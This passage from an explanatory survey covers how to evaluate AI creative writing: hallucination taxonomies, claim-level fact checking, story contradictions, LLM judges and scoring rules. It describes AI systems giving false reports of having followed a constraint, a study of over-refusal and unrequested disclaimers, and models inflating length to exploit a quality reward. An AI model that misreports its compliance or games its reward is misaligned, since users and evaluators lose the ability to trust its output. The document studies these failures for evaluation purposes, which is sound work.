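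| Faithfulness | The output departs from the supplied text | The text places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region, but the summary places it in the mountains |
| Faithfulness | The output contradicts itself | The model reduces an equation to 2*x* = 8 and concludes that *x* = 3 |

Later work has kept this classification. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also counts text that contradicts the instruction as a hallucination. *HAD* (2025), which presents models for detecting hallucinations, includes outputs with the wrong format, length, subject or tone, although it attributes these to "a failure to follow instructions". Under *HAD*'s definition, a nine-line poem is a hallucination if the user asked for eight lines.

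One argument for grouping invented facts with failures to follow instructions is that they may share a cause. Huang and colleagues point out that models tend to focus on nearby words and can stop following the instruction in a long response. The same tendency could make a model depart from an article it is summarising.

But the classification combines problems that evaluators need to keep apart. In the translation example, the model's answer is true, and the user can easily see that it isn't a translation. An invented fact is harder to notice because it looks like a real one. The remedies also differ, since search results can correct a wrong date but won't help a model count lines. If a single hallucination rate includes both problems, a model with a 10% rate might be inventing court cases or writing poems that are too long. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*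 (2025) observes that researchers use several overlapping classifications and are still refining them. Anyone comparing published hallucination rates should therefore check which errors each one includes.

### What the request allows

What counts as a failure depends on how much invention the request licenses.

| Request | Licensed invention | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Free fiction, such as a story about a lighthouse keeper | Almost anything | The story contradicts itself for no purpose |
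| Fiction about real people or events, such as a children's story about Marie Curie | Scenes, dialogue and obvious fantasy | A false statement that readers would take as fact |
| Creative retelling of a supplied text, such as a fable retold as a detective story | New details, dialogue and style | A change to something the user wanted to keep |
| Factual writing, such as a biography | None, though the writer chooses the wording and emphasis | A claim that is false or that no source supports |

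Retellings show why it is useful to distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which add details that can't be verified from it. Both are failures in a summary of "The Tortoise and the Hare". But a user who asks for the fable retold as a detective story presumably wants added details, such as a raincoat for the hare. If the hare wins the race, the retelling contradicts the fable and loses its moral.

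Fiction about real people is the hardest to judge. A reasonable test is whether readers would take a statement as a claim about the real world. No one will believe that Marie Curie had a talking cat, but a child could easily believe that she won three Nobel Prizes, when she won two. The test is less clear for small, plausible details. A historical novelist might invent a breakfast of bread and jam for her, and few readers would object.

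The request can also change which invented facts are allowed. An alternative history can give Curie a third Nobel Prize, but a story in which everything except the cat must be true can't include even an invented breakfast. Evaluators should decide what is allowed before they read the outputs, as they do when deciding whether "wintry" counts as naming winter.

### Checking a text claim by claim

The usual way to check long factual writing is to split it into single claims, look for evidence for each one, and calculate

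supported share = supported claims / all claims

The sentence "Born in Warsaw in 1867, Curie won two Nobel Prizes" contains three claims: Curie's birthplace, her birth year and the number of Nobel Prizes she won. Checking each claim separately lets an evaluator count the other two as correct even if the date is wrong.

Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced an early version, FActScore, in 2023. In 2024, Wei and colleagues introduced LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers, and SAFE, a method for checking the answers. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes how SAFE and several later methods work. In SAFE, a language model breaks the answer into individual facts, writes web searches for each fact, and judges whether the results support or refute it.

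Later methods are designed to choose better claims or check them more efficiently. VeriScore extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute, so it leaves out opinions, for instance. VeriFastScore, from 2025, trains a small model to extract and check all the claims in roughly one pass, and its scores correlate strongly with VeriScore's. FaStFact extracts claims from larger chunks of text and skips the search when the model is confident of the answer. It also uses longer passages as evidence, because a short search snippet may leave out necessary information.

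The supported share doesn't account for what a text leaves out. A biography that consists only of "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" scores 100%. Some tests therefore also check for the facts that a complete answer should contain. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) argues that both approaches miss how facts fit together, because they treat the text as a list of separate claims. If a biography says that Curie discovered radium and then moved to Paris to study, both events are real but in the wrong order.

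Mistakes by the checker also affect the score. If the checker fails to find evidence for 10% of true claims, a completely accurate biography will score about 90%.

### Marie Curie's talking cat

Claim-by-claim checking needs an extra step for fiction. Suppose a user asks for a short children's story about Marie Curie, and the model writes:

> Marie was born in Warsaw, and she went to Paris to study. There she married Pierre. They worked in a shed, where Marie's cat could talk. "Keep stirring!" the cat told her. Marie and Pierre discovered polonium, and then they discovered radium. When she was six, Marie had told her teacher that she would find a new metal one day. She won three Nobel Prizes.

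An evaluator might divide this story into ten claims.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Marie was born in Warsaw | Supported |
| She studied in Paris | Supported |
| She married Pierre | Supported |
| They worked in a shed | Supported |
| They discovered polonium | Supported |
| They discovered radium | Supported |
| Her cat could talk | Licensed invention |
| The cat told her to keep stirring | Licensed invention |
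| At six, she told her teacher she would find a metal | Unsupported |
| She won three Nobel Prizes | Unsupported, and false |

The naive score is 6/10, or 60%, which penalises the story for the cat. If the evaluator leaves out licensed inventions, the formula becomes

adjusted share = supported claims / (all claims − licensed inventions)

and the score is 6/8, or 75%. A method that removes only unverifiable claims might not make this correction. "Her cat could talk" looks like an ordinary claim about a real person, and a checker could reasonably reject it.

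The adjusted score depends on which inventions the evaluator considers licensed. The remark to the teacher could be an acceptable invented scene, because children's stories often include such moments. But it sounds like a real anecdote, and a child might repeat it at school. If the evaluator allows it, the score rises to 6/7, or 86%, so two evaluators who agree on all the facts could still differ by 11 percentage points.

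A story can have a high adjusted score without being good or following the request. If the user had asked for a talking dog, the cat would still not be a hallucination, but the story would fail that criterion on the checklist. The adjusted score is undefined for a story in which every claim is a licensed invention, because the formula would divide by zero.

### Things that don't exist and false premises

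Some tests invite a model to invent facts, such as by asking for the ending of a novel that doesn't exist. Huang and colleagues give a related example about a real novel that the model has not read. Asked how "The Secrets of the Alchemist" ends, the model invents a conclusion in which the hero discovers the secret of the philosopher's stone and shares it with the other characters.

If a test asks only about non-existent novels, a model can get full marks by answering "I don't know this book" every time. A fairer test mixes made-up titles with real ones that the model should be able to describe. Suppose it includes 50 of each. One model invents an ending for 5 of the made-up novels and correctly describes 45 of the real ones. Another invents nothing but describes only 10 of the real ones. The second model hallucinates less but is much less useful. The evaluator should report results for both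 the made-up and the real novels, and check that no published book has any of the made-up titles.

A false premise is an untrue assumption within a request. Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating. The model replied that there was no clear answer, then offered several theories, including one it attributed to "some experts". They suspected that their training data had contained too few false premises for the model to learn to challenge them. They instructed labellers that if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the output should refute the premise, and that answering that it is "not totally clear" isn't good enough.

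In creative writing, a false premise may be intentional. A user who asks for a comic poem about why monks eat socks after meditating wants the model to accept the premise. A test can use the same premise in a factual question and a request for fiction, and check that the model corrects it only in its answer to the question. This would show whether the model can recognise when invention is allowed. A test with only factual questions would reward a model that corrects every false premise, even in fiction.

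### Invented quotations

Quotations are easier to check than most claims because the exact words should appear in a source. If the evaluator has the source, a program can search it for the quotation after standardising punctuation and allowing for marked omissions. Translated quotations usually need a human reader. The evaluator also has to check who spoke the words, since a genuine quotation can be misattributed.

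Invented references have already caused trouble in court. *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions fabricated case citations in a Canadian court filing and fake citations from Google Bard in a filing involving Michael Cohen. We can't tell from these incidents how often models invent references, because we hear only about the ones someone caught.

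Fiction writers can normally invent dialogue, such as what Marie Curie says to her cat. But if a story opens with an invented quotation labelled "Marie Curie, letter to her sister, 1894", readers will assume that the letter exists. The quotation is therefore a failure, even though the same line would be acceptable as dialogue.

Constraints can also lead a model to invent quotations. If a user asks for three quotations from Curie about winter and the model can find only one, an evaluator who checks only the number would reward it for inventing two more. The better response is to give the real quotation and explain that there are no others to offer.

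### Contradictions within a story

A free-form story may have no outside facts to check, but it can still contradict itself. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. A judge, o4-mini, searched each story for contradictions in the timeline, characters, setting, factual details and narration, and had to quote both conflicting passages.

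Longer stories have more room for mistakes, so Li and colleagues also calculated the number of contradictions per 10,000 words for each story and averaged the results. These are some of their figures, all for models from 2025 or earlier:

| Model | Contradictions per story | Average length in words | Contradictions per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning | 0.09 | 9,050 | 0.113 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.16 | 5,584 | 0.305 |
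| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.37 | 8,929 | 0.520 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.15 | 3,724 | 0.541 |
| GPT-4o | 0.09 | 1,241 | 0.711 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o had the same number of contradictions per story, but GPT-4o's stories were about a seventh as long. None of GPT-4o's stories met the length constraint, as all were under 3,000 words. An evaluator who counted only contradictions per story would have rated the two models as equally consistent.

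Most contradictions involved the timeline or details such as names, appearances and quantities. Contradictions about geography came, on average, 31% of the story's length after the original fact, compared with 4.7% for inconsistencies in point of view. A judge that reads a long story in short sections might therefore catch inconsistencies in point of view but miss a change in a town's location.

#### How reliable is the checker?

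To test the judge, Li and colleagues had a model write 200 stories with 1,000 planted contradictions. The judge found 550 of them. Two professional web novelists found only 171, but they earned $1 per story and finished all 200 in two days, so their low count may reflect haste more than how well people can spot contradictions.

Of the passages the judge flagged, 88.4% matched a planted contradiction. This implies about 72 false alarms, or 0.36 per story, almost as many as the 0.37 contradictions per story it found in Claude Sonnet 4.5's writing. The false-alarm rate must have been lower in the main test, at least for GPT-5, because the judge flagged an average of only 0.09 passages per GPT-5 story. Some of the 72 may have been real contradictions that the model added by accident. But when real contradictions are this rare, even a few false alarms can distort the comparison. The judge also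 missed 45% of the planted contradictions, so the true rates could be higher than the reported ones.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a mistake from a deliberate contradiction, such as one that sets up a surprise ending. In one of their examples, a patient is named Michael Johnson in his hospital record but Robert Wilson on his identification card. In another, a woman in Victorian London takes out an iPhone. The first could open a thriller, and the second would make sense in a story about time travel. Before counting a contradiction as an error, an evaluator could ask the judge whether anything else in the story explains it.

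### False reports of compliance

If a model ends a poem with a note such as "I have avoided the word 'winter' throughout", the note is a factual claim, even if everything in the poem is invented. If the word appears in the poem, the model has both broken the constraint and given a false report. Even if the poem avoids the word, a program that searches the whole response can wrongly mark it as a failure because the note contains "winter".

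When a model adds notes saying that its poems follow the user's rule, the evaluator should compare how often the notes appear on poems that comply and on poems that don't. The notes are informative only if they appear less often on the second group. Counting how many notes are true is not enough. If a model writes 100 poems, of which 80 comply, and adds the same note to all of them, the note is true 80% of the time but doesn't help the user find the 20 failures.

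Experiments on related kinds of self-report give some reason for doubt. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. One version learned from recipes in which a program had replaced these ingredients. Another received a higher reward for each ingredient it left out. Neither version's training prompts stated the rule.

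| | Before training | Trained on examples | Trained on rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided all five ingredients | 4.0% | 89.7% | 91.7% |
| Forbidden ingredients it said it would avoid, out of five | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Named at least one when asked what a chef would use | 93.0% | 35.7% | 13.7% |

The trained models usually followed the rule but could rarely state it. The original model's score of 0.48 wasn't an accurate self-report either, since its ingredient lists nearly always included at least one of the five. Adding 20 training examples in which the model named all five ingredients did not help.

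The last row suggests an explanation. The training had made the models less likely to mention these ingredients, even when describing someone else's cooking. A model that has learned not to write "garlic" will also struggle to report that it avoids garlic. This differs from falsely claiming to have followed a rule. The rule here was also learned in training, whereas a model given a rule in the prompt can refer back to it.

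Agarwal argues that the models could still access information about the constraint. When a model listed the ingredients it would use, the list predicted its recipes with 87.8% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for a guess based on how often each ingredient was missing. However, garlic was missing from only 19% of those recipes, so the model had evidently not learned to follow the rule.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) studied broader habits, such as refusing too often or adding unrequested disclaimers. The models answered 300 questions about themselves, 30 times each, and 151 people rated samples of their behaviour. The average correlation between the self-reports and the human ratings was 0.09, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. For wordiness it was 0.40. For responsiveness, the self-reports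 correlated more strongly with ratings from model judges (0.53) than with ratings from people (0.18), so a model judge's agreement with a self-report is only weak evidence that the self-report is accurate.

These results concern general habits rather than a single poem, and a model may do better when it can reread what it has just written. Evaluators can avoid the problem by checking the output directly and verifying the note as well.

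### Does preventing hallucination reduce creativity?

Varied writing and factual accuracy may conflict. Huang and colleagues explain that sometimes selecting less likely words makes a model's text more varied, while always choosing the most likely ones often produces poor prose. They also report that more randomness is associated with more hallucination. If the same randomness produces both fresh images and false dates, reducing it could remove both.

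Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, also expected methods that reduce hallucination to make models less creative. They tested three:

- Chain of Verification (CoVe) has the model write a draft, ask questions to check it, answer them and revise the draft.
- Decoding by Contrasting Layers (DoLa) compares the word scores from an early layer of the model with those from a later one, and favours words whose scores rise between them.
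- Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt.

They applied CoVe and DoLa to stories with up to 39 constraints, and all three methods to programming problems. These are the approximate changes from the models' usual results:

| Method | Variety of phrases in stories | New techniques in code |
|---|---|---|
| CoVe | Up by 2% to 8% | Between −3% and +12.5% |
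| DoLa | Down by up to 8% | Between −2.5% and +3% |
| RAG | – | Between −5% and +3% |

DoLa's results support a trade-off, but CoVe's contradict it. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that DoLa weakens the contribution of early layers that matter for creativity. In their tests, activity in the early layers predicted new programming techniques better than activity in the later layers did. They also propose that CoVe's questions lead a model to consider more possibilities. Alternatively, any second draft might have increased the variety. Having the model revise its stories without checking facts would test this.

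Neither result is strong evidence about creative writing. The story tests used three small models, with between one and eight billion parameters, and measured variety as

variety = (unique pairs / all pairs) × (unique triples / all triples) × (unique fours / all fours)

where the pairs, triples and fours are runs of two, three and four consecutive words in a story. A story that repeats its phrases scores low, but a random string of words scores close to 1. The measure also can't detect an unoriginal plot. Twenty stories about a lonely lighthouse keeper could all score well if each one avoided repeating itself.

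Banerjee and colleagues also measured the coherence of the stories and the share of constraints they met, and both changed little. They did not count false claims in the stories, so the experiment can't show how much creativity a model loses for each hallucination it avoids. To measure that, researchers could apply the same method to biographies and free fiction, then count the false claims in the biographies and have readers compare the originality of the stories.

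There may be no conflict if a method targets only statements that readers would take as fact. A verification step for the Marie Curie story could correct the number of Nobel Prizes and leave the talking cat alone, as long as it doesn't also check the fictional details.

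## Judging quality and weighing it against compliance

A poem about winter can follow instructions to use eight lines and never name the season, yet still be dull. An evaluator who cares about quality as well as compliance must also score what the instructions don't specify. The three main ways to do this are to have experts answer a fixed set of yes/no questions, have readers or judges choose the better of two outputs, and write quality criteria for each prompt.

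### Fixed questions for experts

Psychologists measure creativity in people with the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which set tasks such as finding unusual uses for an object. They score the answers for fluency (how many ideas), flexibility (how many kinds of idea), originality (how rare the ideas are) and elaboration (how much detail). In *Art or Artifice?* (2023), Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues adapted these four dimensions to finished stories. Eight people with a background in creative writing proposed measures for each dimension, and these measures became the 14 yes/no questions of the Torrance Test of Creative Writing. An expert answers each question and gives reasons, and the story's score is the number of yes answers.

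Chakrabarty and colleagues applied the 14 tests to 12 stories by professionals and 36 by ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, with one professional and three model stories for each plot. Three experts assessed each story. The professionals' stories passed 84.7% of the tests, while Claude's passed 30% and ChatGPT's passed 9%.

The experts agreed moderately on single questions, with an average kappa of 0.41, and their total scores had a correlation of 0.69. Chakrabarty and colleagues take these figures as support for the test, but much of the agreement could come from the gap between the professional stories and the models' stories. If the experts had answered at random, saying yes 85% of the time for professional stories and 20% of the time for the models' stories, kappa would still be about 0.34 and the correlation between totals would be about 0.88. The figures therefore show that experts could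 tell professional fiction from what models wrote in 2023, but they are weak evidence that experts would agree about two stories of similar quality.

The test also takes experts a lot of work, since 48 stories required about 2,000 answers with written reasons. Chakrabarty and colleagues tried to replace the experts with three language models, but the models' answers barely correlated with the experts'.

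### Choosing the better of two stories

It is cheaper to collect preferences that people have already expressed. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) draws on Reddit's r/WritingPrompts forum, where users post stories in response to prompts and others vote for the ones they like. Each item is a pair of human-written stories, and the one with more votes counts as better.

Raw votes are a poor guide to quality, so Fein and colleagues filtered the pairs:

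- Both stories needed at least 10 votes, and their totals had to differ by at least 25%.
- The winner had to be the newer story, so that it couldn't win just by being online longer.
- The winner was longer in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

This left 2,480 pairs for testing judges and 43,827 for training them. One kind of trained judge gives each story a score *r* and converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

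*P*(readers prefer A to B) = σ(*r*_A − *r*_B), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ)

If A scores one point higher, readers should prefer it 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, they should prefer it 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

The best judge without this training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes on 73% of pairs, and small open models agreed on 56% to 60%. Trained judges with only a few billion parameters reached 78%. Writing out reasons first lowered a trained judge's accuracy to 72%, although in Pan and colleagues' experiments it made judgments of compliance more accurate.

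Votes measure popularity on one forum, so a judge trained on them learns that forum's taste. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and found that the winners often had a twist or a surprising joke, so a quiet story might do badly even if it is good. They also tested a trained judge on stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and report that its scores matched the preferences of crowd workers. But for each prompt, the workers compared the stories the judge had ranked best and worst out of 64, which is easier than choosing between two good ones.

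A preference is also only relative. The better of two bad poems still wins, and it may win while breaking the user's constraints.

### Quality criteria for each prompt

The third method is closest to a compliance checklist. *WritingBench* (2025) has 1,239 writing prompts, each with its own five criteria, and a specially trained critic model scores the response from 1 to 10 on each criterion, with a written justification. Because the criteria are specific to each prompt, a eulogy and an advertising slogan don't have to meet the same standards.

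The scores are hard to interpret on their own. A 2025 version of ChatGPT-4o averaged 8.16, with averages between 8.1 and 8.4 in all six subject areas. The model may write equally well in all of them, or the critic may give about 8 to any competent response.

Scores from different judges aren't comparable either. In *RLMR*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models for creative writing and scored them on WritingBench with Claude 4 Sonnet instead of the critic model. One of their models, with only eight billion parameters, scored 8.13. This doesn't show that the model writes as well as ChatGPT-4o, because a different judge scored ChatGPT-4o.

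### Poems that obey the form

A single quality score also can't show whether a poem breaks its form or is lifeless. In *POEMetric*, Li, Wang and Wilkinson (2026) score form and theme separately from creativity, emotional effect, imagery and overall quality. They collected 203 published English poems in seven fixed forms, mostly ballads and sonnets, and asked 30 models to write poems with the same form, metre, rhyme scheme and theme. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged all the poems on scales from 1 to 5, and seven experts in poetry or English literature judged a sample of 58.

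| Author | Form | Theme | Creativity | Overall quality | Overall quality, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human poets | – | – | 4.02 | 4.22 | 3.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.14 | 4.98 | 3.31 | 3.20 | 2.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.26 | 4.99 | 2.90 | 3.11 | 2.10 |
| GPT-4o | 3.70 | 4.95 | 2.91 | 2.97 | 1.88 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.74 | 4.99 | 2.84 | 2.93 | 2.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.29 | 4.91 | 2.15 | 1.92 | – |

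Both the judge and the experts rated DeepSeek-R1's poems the best of any model's, but four of the seven models that Li and colleagues examined in detail followed the form better. Theme scores differed little between models. An evaluator who tested only form and theme would have chosen Gemini 2.5 Pro and concluded that it had little left to improve.

The judge's form scores also seem too high. The judge gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's poems 4.26 out of 5 for form, but a program that detected metre and rhyme measured their accuracy at 0.50.

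The comparison with human poets has two weaknesses. First, the judge recognised 80 of the 203 human poems (39.4%), either by reciting the poem or by identifying the poet's style, so it may have scored some of them higher because they were famous. Recognition is unlikely to explain most of the gap, though, because the experts recognised only one of the 13 human poems in their sample and still put human poets 1.06 points ahead of the best model, close to the judge's 1.02. The second and more serious weakness is the selection of poems. Editors had already chosen the human poems for publication, while the models' poems were first attempts in response to a short prompt. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the gap may have changed.

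### How closely judges match readers

The evidence on whether judges can score quality varies greatly with the task. In Li and colleagues' study, the judge and the experts gave the same score 66% of the time, but kappa, which allows for chance and near misses, was only 0.36. The rank correlation was 0.38. Li and colleagues call this strong agreement and point out that human reviewers often agree no better. This level of agreement is enough to detect a one-point gap between groups of poems, but not to trust the score of a single poem.

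Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *RAVEL* much higher agreement on the easier question of which of two texts is better. They had 36 people with backgrounds in writing score model outputs for 200 instructions, then checked how often GPT-5.2 preferred the same output as these experts. Besides the outputs, GPT-5.2 normally received a scoring guide, a list of traits to look for and a reference text, usually by a professional writer. The researchers removed each of these in turn.

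| Judge's agreement with experts | Filling a gap | Expanding an outline | Revising a draft | Writing from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything supplied | 88% | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| No scoring guide | 76% | 78% | 74% | 72% |
| No traits | 78% | 82% | 78% | 76% |
| No reference text | 72% | 64% | 64% | 56% |

Without a reference, the judge did little better than chance on texts written from scratch. A good reference probably helps because it shows what a high score should mean for that kind of writing. The judge can then detect that both outputs are flatter than the reference, and that one is less flat than the other.

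The improvement may be smaller in ordinary use. Feng and colleagues wrote their instructions from the professional texts, so each reference fitted its instruction unusually well. In the *HREF* experiment, showing a judge a human-written answer raised agreement on generation tasks by only six points. A reference could also lead a judge to mark down a good text that takes a different approach.

The least favourable recent result comes from a judge that worked without references. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 stories from r/WritingPrompts with 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judge was Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, and most of the 115 human readers were not professional writers. Neither the judge nor the readers knew who had written each story.

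| Average score out of 5 | Readers, human stories | Readers, AI stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |

Readers rated the human and AI stories about equally on most of the 11 qualities. The only clear differences were in elaboration and authenticity, and both favoured the AI stories. The judge favoured the AI stories on every quality and gave all 100 of them full marks for creativity, so its scores can't show which model writes more creatively. Among the human stories, its scores for surprise had no relationship with the readers' scores (a rank correlation of 0.01), and the highest correlation for any quality was 0.31, for elaboration.

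Other judges are too strict. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), a piece of writing passed as creative if the judge gave it at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality. Only 3 of the 150 creative pieces passed, and none of the 150 uncreative ones did. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing from an originality score of 4 unless they know which judge gave it and what else that judge had scored.

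### Length, ornament and familiar style

Readers tend to prefer longer texts, and judges trained on their choices can learn the same preference. Longer stories won 65% of LitBench's pairs before Fein and colleagues balanced the pairs for length, and a judge trained on the unbalanced pairs strongly preferred the longer story in most cases. Some of the readers' preference may be reasonable, since a longer story has more room for characters and plot. But a model trained on such a judge's scores can raise its own score by adding words. When Liao and colleagues trained a model only on a writing-quality score, its responses grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average, and it became worse at following instructions.

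Judges may also give too much credit for features that are easy to see, such as metaphors, because it is harder to decide whether a poem needed them. In Tutone and colleagues' study, Llama's creativity scores tracked its scores for elaboration more closely than its scores for any other quality, and didn't track surprise at all. Readers' creativity scores most closely tracked qualities such as novelty, originality, surprise and value. In *POEMetric*, the judge gave the human poems 4.67 for literary devices, compared with 3.69 from the experts, but its score for creativity was slightly lower than theirs. The experts read only 13 of these poems, so part of the difference may come from the sample.

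The evidence here suggests that a third bias, which researchers often call self-preference, is a broader preference for AI writing. In Tutone and colleagues' study, Llama favoured AI stories over human ones, although it had written none of them. In *POEMetric*, Gemini 2.5 Pro could have favoured its own poems, but it rated DeepSeek-R1's higher overall, as the experts did.

An evaluator can test a judge for these biases before using it. One test is to take some plain, good poems and write a longer, more ornate version of each that readers like less. If the judge prefers the ornate versions, its quality scores will be misleading. If the judge will compare texts in pairs, the evaluator should show each pair in both orders, as Fein and colleagues did, and check whether the judge still agrees with readers when the shorter text is better.

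### Novelty across several outputs

A judge that reads one story can't tell whether the model tells the same story every time. Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, therefore measure novelty separately from how well the model does the task. In their creative writing test, a model connects a given opening to a given ending. At each step it proposes ten continuations, and software groups those with the same meaning. The novelty score is the entropy of the groups:

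*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of group *i*. *H* is 0 if all ten continuations express the same idea in different words, 0.69 if they divide evenly between two ideas, and 2.30 if they express ten equally likely ideas. A separate panel of judges assesses the finished story for coherence, realism and whether it completes the plot.

Entropy was better than measures based on shared words at matching people's choice of the more varied model (kappa of 0.56, compared with 0.34 to 0.37). But the comparison used practical problems involving everyday objects, so it doesn't show that entropy works as well for stories. Entropy also measures how many directions a model might take, but a reader sees only one and may find it stale.

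### Noise or taste?

When readers show low agreement about quality, they may be trying to judge the same thing and making random errors, in which case averaging more opinions gives a better answer. They may instead like different things, and then the average doesn't represent any particular reader's taste.

The case for noise begins with the fact that averaging works. If the scores of any two readers have a correlation *r*, the average of *n* readers should correlate with the average of another *n* readers by

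reliability = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If individual readers' ratings correlate at *r* = 0.3, the averages of two panels of three readers would correlate at 0.56, and those of two panels of ten at 0.81. Some of the poor results for judges may therefore come from having too few readers. Tutone and colleagues collected about two ratings per story. With the same *r*, an average of two ratings has a reliability of only 0.46, so even a judge that perfectly predicted readers' true average opinion would correlate with the scores at about 0.68.

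There is also evidence that people share standards. Fein and colleagues cite psychological research in which expert writers agreed closely when ranking poetry and prose, and they note that creative writing courses assign many of the same books. Their trained judges predicted 78% of votes, which would not have been possible if preferences for stories had no pattern.

The argument for attributing readers' disagreements to taste is that they can follow a pattern. Jiang and colleagues, for example, found split opinions on open-ended answers. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) compares how three readers scored 30 Korean essays, six by students and six by each of four models. All three gave the students lower average totals than any of the models. But two readers ranked Qwen2 first and the third preferred GPT-4o, and they also disagreed about whether Solar or Llama 3.1 wrote better.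 The readers agreed less on the two creativity criteria than on the totals. With only six essays from each source, however, chance could also have produced these different rankings.

A large panel's average rating can be stable even when its members disagree strongly, so high reliability doesn't show that readers agree. Suppose three of six readers give one poem a 5 and the other three give it a 1, while all six give a second poem a 3. Both poems average 3, and larger panels might give the same averages every time, even though half the readers love the first poem and none love the second.

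A better test is to have the same readers score the same poems again some weeks later. Their disagreement is mostly taste if readers are consistent with themselves but not with one another, and mostly noise if a reader's two sets of scores match each other no better than they match other readers' scores.

Both are probably present, and which matters more depends on the decision. A developer who wants to know whether a new model writes better than the old one for most users can average many readers' scores. Someone choosing poems for an anthology, or training a model that serves people with different tastes, would lose useful information by averaging. Reporting the share of readers who gave each score keeps that information and requires no extra ratings.

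### Average, product or gate

Suppose one response meets every constraint but is mediocre, with a compliance of 1.0 and a quality of 0.4. Another meets only 70% of the constraints but is excellent, with a quality of 0.9. If *c* is compliance and *q* is quality, three common rules give these scores:

| Rule | Compliant but mediocre | Excellent but not fully compliant |
|---|---|---|
| Average: (*c* + *q*) / 2 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
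| Product: *c* × *q* | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Gate: *q* if *c* = 1, otherwise 0 | 0.40 | 0 |

The average and the product rank the excellent response higher, while the gate ranks the compliant one higher. More evidence about the two texts cannot settle which rule is right, because the choice depends on how bad one thinks a violation is.

An average lets good writing compensate for any violation, to a degree that depends on the weights. If compliance has weight *w* and quality has weight 1 − *w*, the two responses tie at *w* = 0.625, and the compliant one wins at any higher weight. A criterion's influence also depends on how much its scores vary. Li and colleagues rank models by averaging their scores for instruction following, creative abilities and overall quality, but the theme scores in the table above differ by at most 0.08, so theme has almost no effect on the ranking.

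Multiplying quality by compliance makes it harder for a strength in one to hide a serious weakness in the other, since a score of zero on either gives zero overall. But the ranking can depend on where the quality scale begins. Suppose a fully compliant poem gets 2 out of 5 for quality, while a poem with a compliance of 0.6 gets 3. Dividing the ratings by 5 gives products of 0.40 and 0.36, so the first poem ranks higher. If the evaluator instead treats the lowest rating, 1, as zero quality, the same ratings become 0.25 and 0.50. The products are then 0.25 and 0.30, so the second poem ranks higher.

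A gate is the easiest rule to explain, and it suits requests in which any violation makes the output useless. The man who wanted a birthday message that didn't mention his aunt's divorce can't use one that does, however charming it is. But a gate gives zero to both a blank page and a superb story that exceeds its 500-word limit by three words. It also magnifies the checker's mistakes, because one wrongly failed criterion reduces the score to zero.

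As a compromise, the evaluator can decide beforehand which constraints are binding. An output that breaks any of these scores zero. Otherwise, its score is an average of quality and compliance with the remaining constraints. For the winter poem, not naming the season would be binding, because it is the point of the exercise. Having exactly eight lines might not be, unless the poem has to fit on a card. If the evaluator also reports compliance and quality separately, readers can apply a different rule.

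### Training on both scores

The choice of rule matters more in training, because a model learns to exploit whatever the rule rewards. Liao and colleagues compared several rules, starting from Qwen2.5-32B each time. A reward model scored the writing, and a language model checked the constraints, passing a response only if it met all of them.

The model writes a group of responses to each prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If the score is the average of quality and compliance, training can make a violating response more likely, even though a compliant response always scores at least as high when compliance is either 0 or 1. Suppose one response complies and has a quality of 0.4, while three violate a constraint and have qualities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. Their scores are 0.70, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, which average about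 0.31. The violating response with a quality of 0.9 scores above that average, so training makes it more likely.

RLMR, Liao and colleagues' method, prevents this by subtracting a penalty *δ* from every violating response. The penalty is just large enough to put the best of them at least a fixed distance *γ* below the new average:

*δ* ≥ (*n* *r*_max + *nγ* − Σᵢ *r*ᵢ) / (*n* − *k*)

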